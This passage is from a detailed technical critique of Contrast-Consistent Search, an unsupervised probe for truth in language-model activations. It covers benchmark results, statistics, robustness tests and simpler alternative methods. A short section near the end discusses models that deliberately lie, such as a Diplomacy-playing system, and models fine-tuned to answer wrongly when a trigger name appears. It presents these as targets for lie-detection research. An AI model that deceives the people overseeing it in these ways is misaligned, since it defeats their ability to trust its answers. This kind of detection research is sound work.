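| DeBERTa | 68.6 | 76.3 | 78.5 | +2.2 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 53.2 | 56.0 | 61.7 | +5.7 | 78.1 |
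| T5 | 55.4 | 58.8 | 71.5 | +12.7 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 76.8 | 80.4 | 82.1 | +1.7 | 89.8 |
| Mean of these five | 62.8 | 67.2 | 71.2 | +4.0 | 83.7 |
| T0 (not in the mean) | 87.9 | 90.5 | 77.6 | −12.9 | 90.5 |

CCS is more accurate than zero-shot prompting on four of the five models included in the mean, but T5 accounts for 12.7 of the 20.1 points in the sum of the five differences. Without T5, the mean lead falls from about 4.0 points to about 1.9.

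The large difference for T5 is probably due largely to weak zero-shot answers. T5 learned to fill in missing stretches of text, with special marker tokens showing where each stretch belongs. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021) points out that a T5 model with only this training has never had to produce ordinary text, since everything it learned to write begins with a marker. A prompt that should be followed by the word "positive" is therefore unlike anything in its training. This explanation is weaker if the T5 model in the benchmark was also trained on other tasks.

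Results for UnifiedQA, a T5 model further trained to answer questions, support this explanation. Its calibrated zero-shot accuracy is 21.6 points higher than T5's, but its supervised ceiling, the accuracy of a probe trained with labels, is only 5.2 points higher. Most of what a labelled probe can read from UnifiedQA was apparently already readable in T5, though not from T5's answers. CCS on T5 is therefore a good example of a probe finding information that is missing from a model's output. It is weaker evidence about whether CCS would beat zero-shot prompting on a model that has learned to answer questions, and on UnifiedQA it does so by only 1.7 points.

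GPT-J's 5.7-point gain also calls for some caution. Its calibrated zero-shot accuracy is 56.0%, not far above chance, and CCS reaches only 61.7%. GPT-J is also the model whose inputs contained unintended tokens after the answer, according to *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*.

Including T0 would reduce the mean lead to about 1.2 points. Burns and colleagues left it out because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets (all except RTE), including some test questions. Its "zero-shot" answers therefore come largely from labelled training on the same tasks, so comparing them with a method that uses no labels would be unfair.

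The exact overlap is uncertain because Burns and colleagues don't specify which version of T0 they used. According to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the basic version was trained on IMDB, Amazon, AG News and DBpedia. T0+ adds PIQA, and T0++ also adds BoolQ and COPA, bringing the total to seven of the ten. Even four would be enough to inflate the zero-shot result. UnifiedQA had trained on one of the ten, BoolQ, and Burns and colleagues kept it because they didn't expect this to matter much.

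The T0 results still show that CCS often fails to find information about the right answers that is present in the activations. T0's labelled training affected its activations as well as its output, and a supervised probe on those activations reaches 90.5% accuracy, compared with 77.6% for CCS. When Burns and colleagues trained a single CCS probe on all ten datasets together, its accuracy on T0 rose to 84.8%, still below that of the model's own answers. The joint training made little difference to the five-model mean, which rose from 71.2% to 71.5%.

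### Sensitivity to the prompt

CCS accuracy also depended less on the wording of the prompt. Burns and colleagues computed the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts for each model and dataset, then averaged over datasets. The mean over five models is 6.1 points for calibrated zero-shot prompting and 3.2 for CCS. The standard deviation is lower for CCS on all five, falling from 7.1 to 2.7 on UnifiedQA, so this difference is more consistent than the difference in accuracy. T0, which is not one of the five, is again the exception, with 2.7 for zero-shot prompting and 3.3 for CCS.

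CCS's steadiness across wordings may come partly from training on all of a dataset's prompts together, with each prompt normalized separately. A direction that works for only one wording has a high loss on the rest. Zero-shot prompting answers each prompt on its own. A user could ask the model the same question in nine wordings and combine the answers, but the benchmark doesn't include this.

A small spread in accuracy across prompt wordings is useful when there are no labels for finding the best wording, but it doesn't guarantee high accuracy. On RoBERTa, CCS varied less than zero-shot prompting (4.1 points against 6.2) but was less accurate.

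### The better of two labelings

Burns and colleagues kept the better of each probe's two labelings, which gave CCS an advantage over zero-shot prompting. Zero-shot answers already have a meaning, so a zero-shot accuracy of 45% could not be turned into 55% by swapping the labels.

Random guesses on 400 questions score about 52% on average when the better of the two labelings is chosen. Coin flips get 200 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(400 × ¼) = 10. The average distance from 200, in either direction, is about 0.8 standard deviations, or 8 questions. Choosing the better labeling turns a score below 200 into one equally far above it, so the average rises to 208. On COPA, which has 200 test questions, the average is almost 53%.

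This kind of luck adds almost nothing to a good probe's score, because a probe with a true accuracy of 60% would have to fall four standard deviations below its average before the other labeling scored better. The two-point gain therefore applies only to probes that are close to guessing, and it cannot explain CCS's results on T5 or UnifiedQA.

A probe's accuracy can be far from 50% even if the probe hasn't found a truth direction. Suppose four probes follow arbitrary features of the text that match the right answers 30%, 45%, 55% and 70% of the time, an average of 50%. If each probe is scored with whichever labeling gives the higher accuracy, the scores become 70%, 55%, 55% and 70%, and the average rises to 62.5%. The relevant chance level is therefore the score of a probe in a random direction. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger found that such probes average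 75% on some easy datasets.

The choice of labeling could also reduce the measured spread across prompts. If Burns and colleagues chose a labeling separately for each prompt, accuracies of 45% and 55% would both count as 55%, whereas a single choice for all prompts of a dataset would leave the spread unchanged. They describe the choice as one for "a given test set", which could mean either. They report no results with the labeling fixed in advance, so the total effect on the 71.2% is unknown.

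*Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS* raises a smaller concern about the test sets. The code normalized the activations before splitting the questions into training and test sets, so the test questions influenced the means. The normalization didn't use labels, and the problem probably matters little, since users of CCS have to compute means from their own questions anyway.

### The significance test

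Burns and colleagues report that the lead of CCS over zero-shot prompting is statistically significant at the 0.00001 level. Their test treats the 3,800 test questions as independent samples. Each answer is either right or wrong, so its variance is at most ¼, and the standard error of the average accuracy is at most

1 / (2√3800) ≈ 0.8 percentage points

Each question is put to several models in several wordings, but the test cautiously doesn't count these repetitions as extra data, because answers to the same question are correlated. The test divides the squared difference in accuracy by the squared standard error. (The formula in the paper omits the square on the difference.) For 71.2% and 67.2%, the ratio is (4/0.8)² = 25. A ratio at least this large would have a probability of about 6 in 10 million if there were no real difference.

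This calculation treats the 67.2% as fixed, although it comes from the same finite set of questions. If both accuracies had independent errors of 0.8 points, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.15 points and the probability about 1 in 2,000. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because both methods answered the same questions and likely got many of the same ones wrong. A test on the paired answers would be more suitable, but the lead on this benchmark is unlikely to be due to chance in which questions were sampled.

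The test does not show whether CCS would beat zero-shot prompting on another model. The relevant sample for that question is the five models, whose differences range from −2.2 to +12.7 points, with a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 5.6. The standard error is therefore 5.6/√5 = 2.5 points. A simple t-test gives a p-value of about 0.18, and the 95% interval runs from about −3 to +11 points, so the five results are only weak evidence about a sixth model. The calculation is a rough guide, because the models are not a random sample and UnifiedQA is descended from T5.

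If training finds a poor direction for a new dataset, the probe makes errors throughout that dataset's 400 test questions. Because these errors share a cause, testing more questions from the same dataset would measure that probe's accuracy more precisely but show little about how often CCS finds a good direction.

### The gap to the supervised ceiling

Burns and colleagues used zero-shot prompting mainly as a standard for judging CCS, so equal accuracy would have been a success. In mean accuracy, CCS exceeded calibrated zero-shot prompting or came within about two points of it on all five models, which supports the claim that the method is competitive. The results give much weaker support to the claim that CCS is generally more accurate, because the size of its lead depends heavily on T5. The consistency loss may also not fully explain CCS's accuracy, since the simpler CRC-TPC reached 70.1%.

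CCS is wrong on 28.8% of the questions, compared with 16.3% for the labelled probe, which is the supervised ceiling. Both methods use the same activations, so a lack of information cannot explain the whole 12.5-point difference. A direction that satisfies the two losses can therefore be considerably less accurate than one fitted to the right answers.

Some of the accuracy gap between CCS and logistic regression may come from quirks of a dataset, which a probe trained with labels can learn as well as the truth, rather than from knowledge that CCS missed. For example, if the wrong endings in a story dataset happened to be shorter, the probe could use their length. Logistic regression may also underestimate how accurate a labelled probe can be. For GPT-J, it takes 8,192 activations as input but trains on at most 600 different questions, so it might do better with more data.

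CCS achieves 63% of the labelled probe's improvement over the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, and calibrated zero-shot prompting achieves 51% of it. The share for CCS is 81% on UnifiedQA, which was trained on labelled question-answering examples, and 42% on GPT-J, which was trained only to predict text.

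## Tests of whether the probe reads more than the model's answers

A probe can beat zero-shot prompting without having found a truth direction. It might recover the answer the model is about to give, with the model's bias corrected. It might rely on some quirk of its training data. Or it might track the likely answer, meaning the one that would usually follow such a question in human writing. In the ten benchmark datasets, the likely answer is usually correct, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether a probe tracks the likely answer or the correct one.

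Burns and colleagues ran four further experiments to test what CCS responds to. They put a misleading passage in front of the prompts, tried a model whose output had little to do with the question, moved probes from one dataset to another, and varied the layer and the amount of training data.

### A prefix of absurd answers

The misleading passage is a short quiz with absurd answers. In it, the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, telescopes use beams from the eye, and the square root of banana is 42. Burns and colleagues hoped that a model would imitate the quiz and answer the real question wrongly, even if the model represented the right answer.

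With the prefix, UnifiedQA's calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The table gives the results for all six models, in percent, with changes in percentage points.

| Model | Zero-shot | Zero-shot with prefix | Change | CCS | CCS with prefix | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 65.6 | +1.3 | 62.1 | 62.2 | +0.1 |
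| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 75.5 | −0.8 | 78.5 | 75.4 | −3.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 59.2 | +3.2 | 61.7 | 61.2 | −0.5 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 56.0 | −2.8 | 71.5 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 70.9 | −9.5 | 82.1 | 83.8 | +1.7 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 88.2 | −2.3 | 77.6 | 75.0 | −2.6 |

The prefix hardly affected the other five models, and GPT-J's answers improved. One critic objected that this leaves the robustness of CCS almost untested. Either CCS avoids a failure that is rare, or its robustness is still unknown.

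The results support the objection, because the evidence that CCS is robust to the prefix comes from one model, UnifiedQA. Across the models other than UnifiedQA and T0, the prefix raised zero-shot accuracy by an average of 0.2 points and lowered CCS accuracy by just under half a point. On DeBERTa and T0, CCS lost more accuracy than zero-shot prompting did.

Even on UnifiedQA, it isn't clear that the false answers caused the drop in accuracy. Burns and colleagues found that the model behaved much the same when the quiz answers were correct. They suggest that the prefix may lower accuracy because it makes the prompt unlike the texts the model was trained on. To look for signs of imitation, they listed the tokens to which UnifiedQA gave the highest probability on IMDB film reviews. The top two were "positive" and "negative" when there was no prefix. Adding the prefix made both less probable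 relative to other tokens, and many of the top tokens were then numbers, like several of the quiz answers.

They count this as some evidence that the model imitates its context in a meaningful sense. But here the model imitates the form of the answers, and a quiz with correct numerical answers could have the same effect. A model that had learned to answer wrongly would score below 50% on questions with two possible answers, but UnifiedQA still got 70.9% right. The prefix made its answers less reliable without reversing them. The paper's abstract describes a stronger condition, in which models are "prompted to generate incorrect answers".

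There are also reasons to expect a probe to withstand this prefix. The quiz is the same in every text, so part of its effect on the activations is a constant shift, which normalization subtracts. Burns and colleagues seem to have trained the probes on texts that included the prefix, which would have let the probes adapt to it. The labelled probe's accuracy also barely changed, from 89.8% to 90.1% on UnifiedQA, so the activations still contained information about the right answers.

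The result depends on where the activations come from. The main experiments on UnifiedQA used encoder activations. When Burns and colleagues used decoder activations instead, the prefix lowered the accuracy of CCS from 81.0% to 73.5%, nearly as large a drop as in the model's own answers. They conclude that earlier parts of the network are more robust and less tied to the output.

The two settings differ in the encoder's input as well as in the position in the network. The encoder receives the candidate answer only in the first setting, so some of the extra robustness could come from processing the answer together with the question.

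The encoder result is evidence that CCS on UnifiedQA does more than copy the model's output, since the output got worse and the probe didn't. But the result doesn't distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks the likely answer. A quiz about the Olympics doesn't change whether "positive" is the usual description of an enthusiastic review, so both probes should be equally stable.

### Demonstrations that do mislead a model

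*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) describes a much more effective way to mislead GPT-J. Each prompt contains up to 40 worked examples of the same task as the final question. In the misleading version, the labels are systematically swapped, so all sports articles might be labelled "business", for example. Averaged over 14 classification datasets, GPT-J's calibrated accuracy was 65.5% after correct examples and 37.4% after swapped ones.

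Here the model did imitate the errors. On the datasets with more than two classes, Halawi and colleagues counted how often GPT-J chose the specific wrong label that the examples suggested. After 40 examples, it did so about twice as often as at the start. A merely confused model would have spread its errors over all the wrong labels. Random labels also hurt performance, but only about half as much as swapped ones.

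They used a technique called the logit lens to see how the error arises. It applies the model's final output step directly to the activations after an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers, which gives a prediction for each layer. In GPT-J, predictions after correct and swapped examples were about equally accurate in the early layers, but their accuracy diverged at around layers 13 and 14 of 28 on nearly all datasets. With swapped examples, stopping after layer 16 raised accuracy from 37.4% to 47.7%.

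So the middle of the network can be closer to the right answer than the output, as Burns and colleagues had argued. But the effect is limited. Stopping early recovered about 10 of the 28 points that GPT-J had lost, and it gained less than three points in GPT2-XL and about one in GPT-NeoX.

Halawi and colleagues did not apply CCS to these prompts, but the prompts would be a harder test for it than the absurd quiz. Researchers would have to fix the probe's labeling beforehand, on prompts without false examples, instead of reporting the better of the two labelings. Suppose a task has two possible answers and the swapped examples lead a model to represent the wrong answer to every question. A probe that follows this representation gets 0% right, but the better labeling would score 100%, and a model completely misled by the prompt would look perfectly robust.

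### Outputs that carry little information

If CCS only recovered what is in the output, it should fail when the output is useless. Burns and colleagues created such a case by using DeBERTa before its retraining on inference data, when it had only learned to fill in hidden words.

This training selects 15% of the tokens in a text, replaces most of them with a mask symbol, and has the model predict the original tokens. If a text contains no mask symbols, the most probable output at each position is usually the token already there, so it does not indicate whether the text is true.

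They also moved the answer away from the end of the text. Each prompt began with "The following movie review expresses a [label] sentiment:", where "[label]" was "positive" or "negative", and ended with a review from the Amazon dataset. As usual, the probe read the activations of the last token, which was now part of the review. DeBERTa processes text in both directions at once, so these activations can still reflect the label at the start. But a sentiment word is not a particularly likely prediction at this position.

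For comparison, they extracted an answer from the output at the same position. Let l_pos and l_neg be the model's scores for the words "positive" and "negative" at the last token. The comparison method computes

(l_pos − l_neg for x⁺) − (l_pos − l_neg for x⁻)

and predicts "positive" when the result is above a threshold that balances the predictions. This measures whether putting "positive" in the prompt makes the model favour "positive" at the end more than putting "negative" there does, and how much this varies with the review.

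On 400 test reviews, CCS classified 93.7% correctly and the output-based method 71.6%. CCS had reached a similar accuracy, around 94%, with the retrained DeBERTa and the original prompts. The 22-point gap between the two methods is far too large to be due to chance on 400 reviews, and it is good evidence that the probe doesn't need an informative output at the token it reads.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the probe recovers more than the model's output can reveal. The usual way to get an answer from a model of this kind is to put a mask symbol where the label should be and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" at that position. Burns and colleagues don't report this method's accuracy for this model, and it could well be much higher than 71.6%. The experiment shows that CCS beats a poor way of reading the output, on a single dataset from one of the easiest tasks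 in the benchmark.

DeBERTa's training also suggests what the probe might be detecting. Training replaces a tenth of the tokens selected for prediction with random words instead of the mask symbol, and the model has to restore the originals. To do this, it must detect when a visible word doesn't fit the rest of the text, such as "negative" in front of a glowing review. A feature that registers poor fit would separate the two halves of a contrast pair very well, and it would be a feature for the likely answer. This example can't distinguish such a feature from one for truth, because calling a glowing review negative is both unlikely and false.

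### Transfer between datasets

A probe that has learned a quirk of one dataset should fail on another. To check for this, Burns and colleagues trained a probe on each of the ten datasets and tested it on all ten. In many of these combinations, the two tasks are unrelated and use different answer words, such as "Yes" and "No" in one and "positive" and "negative" in the other.

For most datasets, the transferred probes did about as well as those trained on the dataset itself. Probes trained on Amazon reviews had an average transfer accuracy of 71.8%, compared with 71.2% for CCS without transfer, a difference within the margin of error. Burns and colleagues suspect that simple tasks make good training data because right and wrong answers to them differ especially clearly in the model's activations. They take the results as evidence that models may have one representation of truth for all tasks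 and that CCS approximately finds it.

They normalized the activations separately for each dataset, including the test dataset. The transferred probe therefore keeps its direction but gets a new threshold, which is the average difference between the two texts of a pair, measured along that direction in the new dataset. Suppose that in a balanced dataset of reviews, the difference is 3 when the first answer is right and 1 when it is wrong, so the threshold is 2. In a second balanced dataset, the differences might be 9 and 7. With the old threshold of 2, the probe would choose the first answer every time and be right on half the pairs. With the new threshold of 8, it would be right on all of them.

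The experiment thus allows the boundary between true and false to differ between tasks, and only the direction transfers. This does not rule out a common truth direction, but the result would be stronger if the boundary had transferred too.

Burns and colleagues also chose the better of the two labelings for each test set, so the side of a direction that counted as true on one dataset could count as false on another. If a probe trained on reviews got only 25% of the story endings right, it would be scored as 75% accurate. A real truth direction should have the same true side on every dataset, and these accuracies can't show whether the probe's direction did.

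In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger tested for a shared direction by training one probe on several datasets. He used UnifiedQA and GPT-J, and only datasets on which a probe trained with labels reached at least 90% accuracy. The joint probe was not significantly less accurate than probes trained separately for each dataset, and it averaged 92% on UnifiedQA. Roger concludes that CCS finds a property the datasets share rather than a different odd rule for each, but adds that nobody knows whether this property corresponds to the model's beliefs.

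Training one probe on several datasets together doesn't determine which side of the direction is true either. A direction that marks the true text in reviews and the false text in stories has the same loss as one that marks the true text in both.

Transfer rules out explanations that only work for one dataset, such as a preference for "choice 1" or a response to particular words in film reviews. It does not rule out the possibility that the probe reads which answer is likely. Whether the task is to name the topic of an article, finish a story or judge a review, one of the two candidate answers fits the text better, and the dataset nearly always counts that answer as correct. A direction for "this answer fits" would therefore also transfer between all ten datasets.

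### Middle layers

Burns and colleagues also reasoned that if CCS recovered the model's output, it should work best in the last layer, which is closest to that output. They ran it on every second layer of each model. In T5 and UnifiedQA, activations from the middle of the network gave higher accuracy than those at the end. For both models, the main experiments used the last encoder layer, which is about halfway through the network.

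A probe that does well on the middle layers does not depend on the final step from activations to words, but it may still be reading the model's forthcoming answer. A model computes its answer over many layers, so a representation of that answer should appear before the last one. Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to read fairly accurate predictions from GPT-J after 16 of its 28 layers. With correct examples in the prompt, these predictions were right 64.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% for the full model.

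A test by Roger is more revealing about the last layer. In the benchmark, the text almost always ends with the candidate answer. Roger added a little text after it, reasoning that a feature for the truth of a statement should still be detectable slightly later. On UnifiedQA's encoder, the addition made no difference. On GPT-J, adding a full stop did not reduce accuracy, but adding "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" made CCS much less accurate in the last layer. Its accuracy fell less eight layers earlier.

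Roger speculates that GPT-J may build up abstract features in its middle layers, then near the last layer drop those that don't help predict the next token. Whether a candidate answer is right often affects the text directly after it, but after "Mark for this question:" the model has to predict a different continuation. If Roger is right, what CCS finds in GPT-J's last layer is partly a feature of the upcoming text.

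The added words did not reduce the labelled probe's accuracy, even in the last layer, so the information was still there but CCS no longer found it. This fits how CCS works. Without labels, it finds some property that differs clearly between the two texts, and the added words can change which property it finds. Roger recommends using earlier layers for GPT models. The main benchmark used the last layer, so GPT-J's 61.7% may understate what CCS can do with that model.

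### Training on a few pairs

In the last experiment, Burns and colleagues tested how hard the direction is to find by training CCS on 1, 2, 4 and more contrast pairs. For each number of pairs, they averaged the accuracy over 32 random samples. More pairs helped, but a small number was often enough. On some datasets, a single pair produced a good probe, although the results varied widely. They infer that the direction CCS learns is relatively easy to find and that truth is a salient feature.

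These probes used less data than usual, but more than just the training pairs. If the mean of each half came from a single pair, it would equal that pair's activations, and normalization would turn both vectors into zeros. The means must therefore have come from a larger set of questions. The training pairs for each dataset also all came from the prompt with the highest zero-shot accuracy, and identifying that prompt requires labels.

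These aids help explain why one pair can work. Suppose a model has 1,000 activations and the probe's weights are the difference between the normalized activations of the two training texts. The probe then answers a new question by whether that question's difference points the same way. Suppose also that truth contributes 10 or −10 to each difference along one fixed direction, and everything else adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every activation.

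Truth then makes up only 100 of about 1,100 units of the squared length of a difference, or 9%. To compare two differences, the probe multiplies them activation by activation and adds up the products. Truth contributes 100 or −100 to this sum, while the noise has a standard deviation of about 35. The probe gets more than 99% of new questions right, if its two groups are given the right labels. It can do this even though truth is a small part of each difference, because truth always acts along the same direction while the noise keeps changing.

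A random direction would average about 60% in this example if it received the better of the two labelings. The real baseline can be higher. Roger found that untrained probes reached 75% on some easy datasets. In the simplified model, a random direction would do that well only if truth, or something closely correlated with it, made up half of the squared length. A probe trained on one pair should therefore be compared with an untrained probe, whose accuracy Burns and colleagues didn't measure.

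In a reply under Roger's post, one of the paper's authors welcomed the random baseline and took its high accuracy as further evidence that good directions are salient. The author also doubted that random probes do as well on most models and datasets, and pointed out that raising accuracy from 75% to 95% still removes four fifths of the errors. Both points are reasonable. The high baseline means CCS deserves less credit on easy datasets, but it supports the claim that the difference between right and wrong answers is very noticeable in the activations there.

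A probe can learn a property from one pair if the property affects the differences consistently, whether it is truth, the likely answer or the tone of a review. The salience of a direction is therefore not evidence of which property it represents. If anything, one would expect the likely answer to be prominent in a model trained to predict text, because the model needs it for that task.

### Deception and other untested cases

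Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on a model that was deliberately lying, because they knew of no suitable set-up. Their example of such a case is Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and can gain by deceiving each other. A system trained to win at it might learn to lie in ways that are hard to detect, while still representing internally that it is lying. They suggest that detecting lies in such a setting would be a good stress test for CCS. They also think the method may need changes for this, such as a way to ensure that it recovers whether a statement is true rather than what the model says.

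Neither of the two losses currently distinguishes what is true from what the model would say, because the model would normally assert exactly one of a statement and its negation, just as exactly one of them is true. This hardly matters on most of the benchmark, where the model would usually say what is true. For a model that lies systematically, CCS would work only if the probe tracked truth rather than what the model would say.

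Another stated limitation is that CCS requires a model to be able to judge whether a statement is true and to do so while reading it, and nobody knows exactly when both conditions hold. Burns and colleagues also tested only questions with two clear-cut answers.

In the companion post, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*, Burns writes that the experiments don't show that existing models have beliefs in a very meaningful sense, or that CCS can tell such beliefs apart from what a person would say. He also reports that the method still occasionally does no better than chance and seems less consistent on models that, like GPT-J, predict text from left to right.

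Burns guesses that the models of the time may have represented only something like "what a human would say is true", with no separate feature for the model's own beliefs. If he is right, CCS could not have found such a feature, but all four experiments could still have produced the same results, because people can answer the benchmark's questions.

Testing whether the probe tracks truth or common human belief would require questions that people often get wrong and the model could get right, such as those about the misconceptions collected in *TruthfulQA*. To distinguish truth from the model's output, a test would need a model that reliably gives false answers to questions it could answer correctly. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* later introduced such models, fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt.

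## Which parts of the method produce the accuracy

CCS combines contrast pairs, a separate normalization of each half, and a loss that rewards confident and consistent probabilities. On the original benchmark, two methods that keep the pairs and the normalization but replace the loss come within about one percentage point of CCS's accuracy, even though the loss is the only part that expresses a logical property of truth.

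### Two simpler methods

Burns and colleagues call the two methods contrastive representation clustering (CRC). Both start from the difference between the normalized activations of a pair's two texts:

c = φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)

Subtracting one text's activations from the other's removes whatever affects both equally, such as the topic of the question. The effect of truth remains, because one text is true and the other false. If that effect is strong, the differences should fall into two groups, one for questions whose right answer is "Yes" and one for the rest.

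CRC-TPC looks for these groups along the top principal component, the direction in which the differences vary most. It projects each difference onto that direction and takes the answer from the sign of the result. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the normalized differences are (0, 2) for "Yes" questions and (0, −2) for "No" questions. All the variation lies along the second axis, so CRC-TPC finds the truth direction with one standard calculation and no random start.

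High variance is not always a sign of importance. A network can represent one feature with large numbers and another with small ones, and later layers can rescale both. Burns and colleagues therefore also tried bimodal salience search (BSS), which looks for a direction along which the differences form two tight clusters, whatever their scale. If z = θ · c is the projection of a difference onto the direction θ, BSS minimizes

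L = [var(z | z < 0) + var(z | z ≥ 0)] / var(z)

For example, projections of −3, −2, 2 and 3 have a variance of 0.25 within each cluster and 6.5 overall, so the loss is about 0.08. Projections of −3, −1, 1 and 3 are less clearly clustered and have a loss of 0.4. Multiplying all the projections by ten changes neither loss. BSS uses gradient descent from 20 random starts and keeps the direction with the lowest loss.

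The table gives accuracy in percent. The mean leaves out T0, as before.

| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean of these five | T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 | 77.6 |
| CRC-TPC | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 70.1 | 65.3 |
| BSS | 63.6 | 77.9 | 61.9 | 67.4 | 80.0 | 70.2 | 79.0 |

CCS has the highest mean accuracy, but it leads CRC-TPC by only 1.1 points, a gap with a p-value of about 0.17 under the test Burns and colleagues used for their main result. The simpler methods are also fairly robust to the quiz with absurd answers. On UnifiedQA, the quiz lowered zero-shot accuracy by 9.5 points and CRC-TPC accuracy by 2.1 points, while BSS accuracy rose by 3.4 points.

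### The case for the contrast pairs

These results suggest that most of the accuracy comes from the contrast pairs. Writing the same question with two opposite answers isolates the relevant difference, and several methods of finding a prominent direction can then find it. If so, the result depends mainly on what differs between the two texts, and adding further logical conditions to the loss may not help much. That would weaken the hope that researchers can single out truth by describing its logical structure.

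The comparison shows that the loss can be replaced, but it doesn't measure how much the contrast pairs contribute, since all three methods need them. The alternatives also share more with CCS than they appear to. In a 2024 post, the research group EleutherAI argued that principal component analysis on contrast pairs already implies consistency under negation.

To see why, let a and b be the weighted sums for the two texts of a pair, a = θ · φ̃(x⁺) and b = θ · φ̃(x⁻). Both average zero after normalization, so the variance of their difference is

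mean (a − b)² = mean a² + mean b² − 2 · mean ab

CRC-TPC picks the direction of length one that makes this as large as possible. The terms a² and b² are large when the weighted sums are far from zero, which corresponds to confident probabilities. The term −2ab is positive when a and b have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. CRC-TPC therefore rewards consistency too, so the near tie on the benchmark doesn't show that consistency is unimportant.

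### What the averages hide

CCS and CRC-TPC have similar mean accuracy, but they differ more on individual models. CRC-TPC is 3.6 points more accurate than CCS on RoBERTa, 3.3 points less accurate on UnifiedQA and 12.3 points less accurate on T0. T0's labelled training on the same tasks matters less here than in the comparison with zero-shot prompting, because both methods use the same activations.

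Such gaps matter to a user without labels, who can't check which method works better on a new model. They also show that the methods often find different directions. The CCS probe has a constant b that CRC-TPC lacks. This could explain the difference only indirectly, by changing which weights the training finds, because b cancels when the probe compares the two texts of a pair.

### Untrained probes and successive directions

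If contrast pairs make the difference between right and wrong answers prominent, many directions should work to some extent. Roger's results in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* support this. Untrained probes reached 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, though trained CCS probes did clearly better.

Roger also tested whether the direction CCS finds is the only good one. Using an idea from Nora Belrose, he trained 20 probes in sequence, requiring each probe's direction to be orthogonal (at right angles) to those of all the earlier probes. He called this recursive CCS.

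When Roger trained on all the datasets together, average accuracy fell only slightly over the 20 orthogonal probes, especially on UnifiedQA, where the first probe was 92% accurate and the second 91%. At least 20 orthogonal directions were therefore good candidates for a truth direction, and ordinary CCS returns one of them. Separate runs on the same dataset still gave fairly similar directions where accuracy was high. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal ones, and Roger regards 0.4 between two runs as quite large. Two random directions in UnifiedQA's 1,024 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.03 of zero.

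Roger concludes that identifying a model's beliefs may take more than the one to three bits of information Burns had expected. He found that combinations of the 20 directions were often good probes too, although he ran this check with older code and didn't publish the results. If each direction can be included or left out, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, and choosing one takes 20 bits.

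A co-inventor of CCS replied under the post that 20 orthogonal directions may not represent 20 different features. If true and false texts form two well-separated clusters in a space with many dimensions, many planes can separate them. Whether the probes classify new questions differently matters more than whether their directions are orthogonal.

An example from the same discussion supports this reply. Suppose a model has four activations, all equal to 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. Each activation is a perfect classifier, and the four directions are orthogonal, but they all carry the same information. Counting orthogonal directions therefore overstates both the number of candidate features and the number of bits needed to choose among them.

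The accuracies don't show whether the probes would disagree on other questions. Two probes that are right 92% and 91% of the time can disagree on at most 17% of the questions in these datasets, because at least one of them must be wrong wherever they disagree. They would agree on most of these questions even if they tracked different things, so the 20 could include both a direction for truth and one for the likely answer.

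In another experiment, Roger used labels to compute the difference between the average activations of true and false texts, then removed that direction from the data. The accuracy of both CCS and a probe trained with labels fell to about 50%. He concludes that one direction contains all the information about truth that a linear probe can use, and that CCS doesn't find it, since removing the CCS direction lowers accuracy by only about one point. The inventor replied that this suggests there is functionally only one truth-like feature.

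A linear probe's poor accuracy after one direction is removed is weak evidence for a single feature. Suppose one feature raises the first activation for true texts and a separate feature raises the second, so that true texts average (1, 1) and false texts average (−1, −1). Removing the direction (1, 1) leaves only the difference between the two activations, which averages zero for both kinds of text. A linear probe then separates them poorly, even though the data contained two features. A commenter obtained this result with artificial data.

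The experiment does show that a direction can classify well without capturing all the information relevant to the classification. Roger found that logistic regression has the same limitation. Removing the CCS direction from a model's activations is therefore not a reliable way to see how the model behaves without information about truth.

### Accuracy without consistency

Roger's measurements raise doubts about whether CCS probes are consistent. On test questions, the loss was sometimes above 0.2, the loss a probe would get by giving every text a probability of 0.4. The probes had overfitted, meeting the two conditions on the training pairs but often not on new ones.

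The original paper charts UnifiedQA's probabilities on COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, and most questions fall near 0 or 1. Roger learned that the chart showed the training questions. When he repeated it for the test questions, an extra group appeared around 0.5. The probe often gave both texts of a pair a high probability of being true, or both a low one, so the averaged answer was close to 0.5. It still usually gave the true text the higher probability, and this comparison determines the answer.

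Replying to Roger's post, the inventor said the test loss was interesting but accuracy was much more important. CCS needs no labels, so a user can include the hard questions in the training data and has less need for a probe that works on new ones. This is a fair defence of CCS as a way of sorting a fixed set of questions, but it does not show that CCS succeeds by finding a direction that behaves like truth on texts outside the training set.

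### What each loss contributes

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, a workshop paper from November 2025, Schouten and Bloem tested the two losses separately. They used layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, a language model Meta released in 2023, and nine datasets, including four from the original benchmark. They trained each probe with 30 different random seeds and read activations at either the answer token or the full stop after it. Their probes had no constant b.

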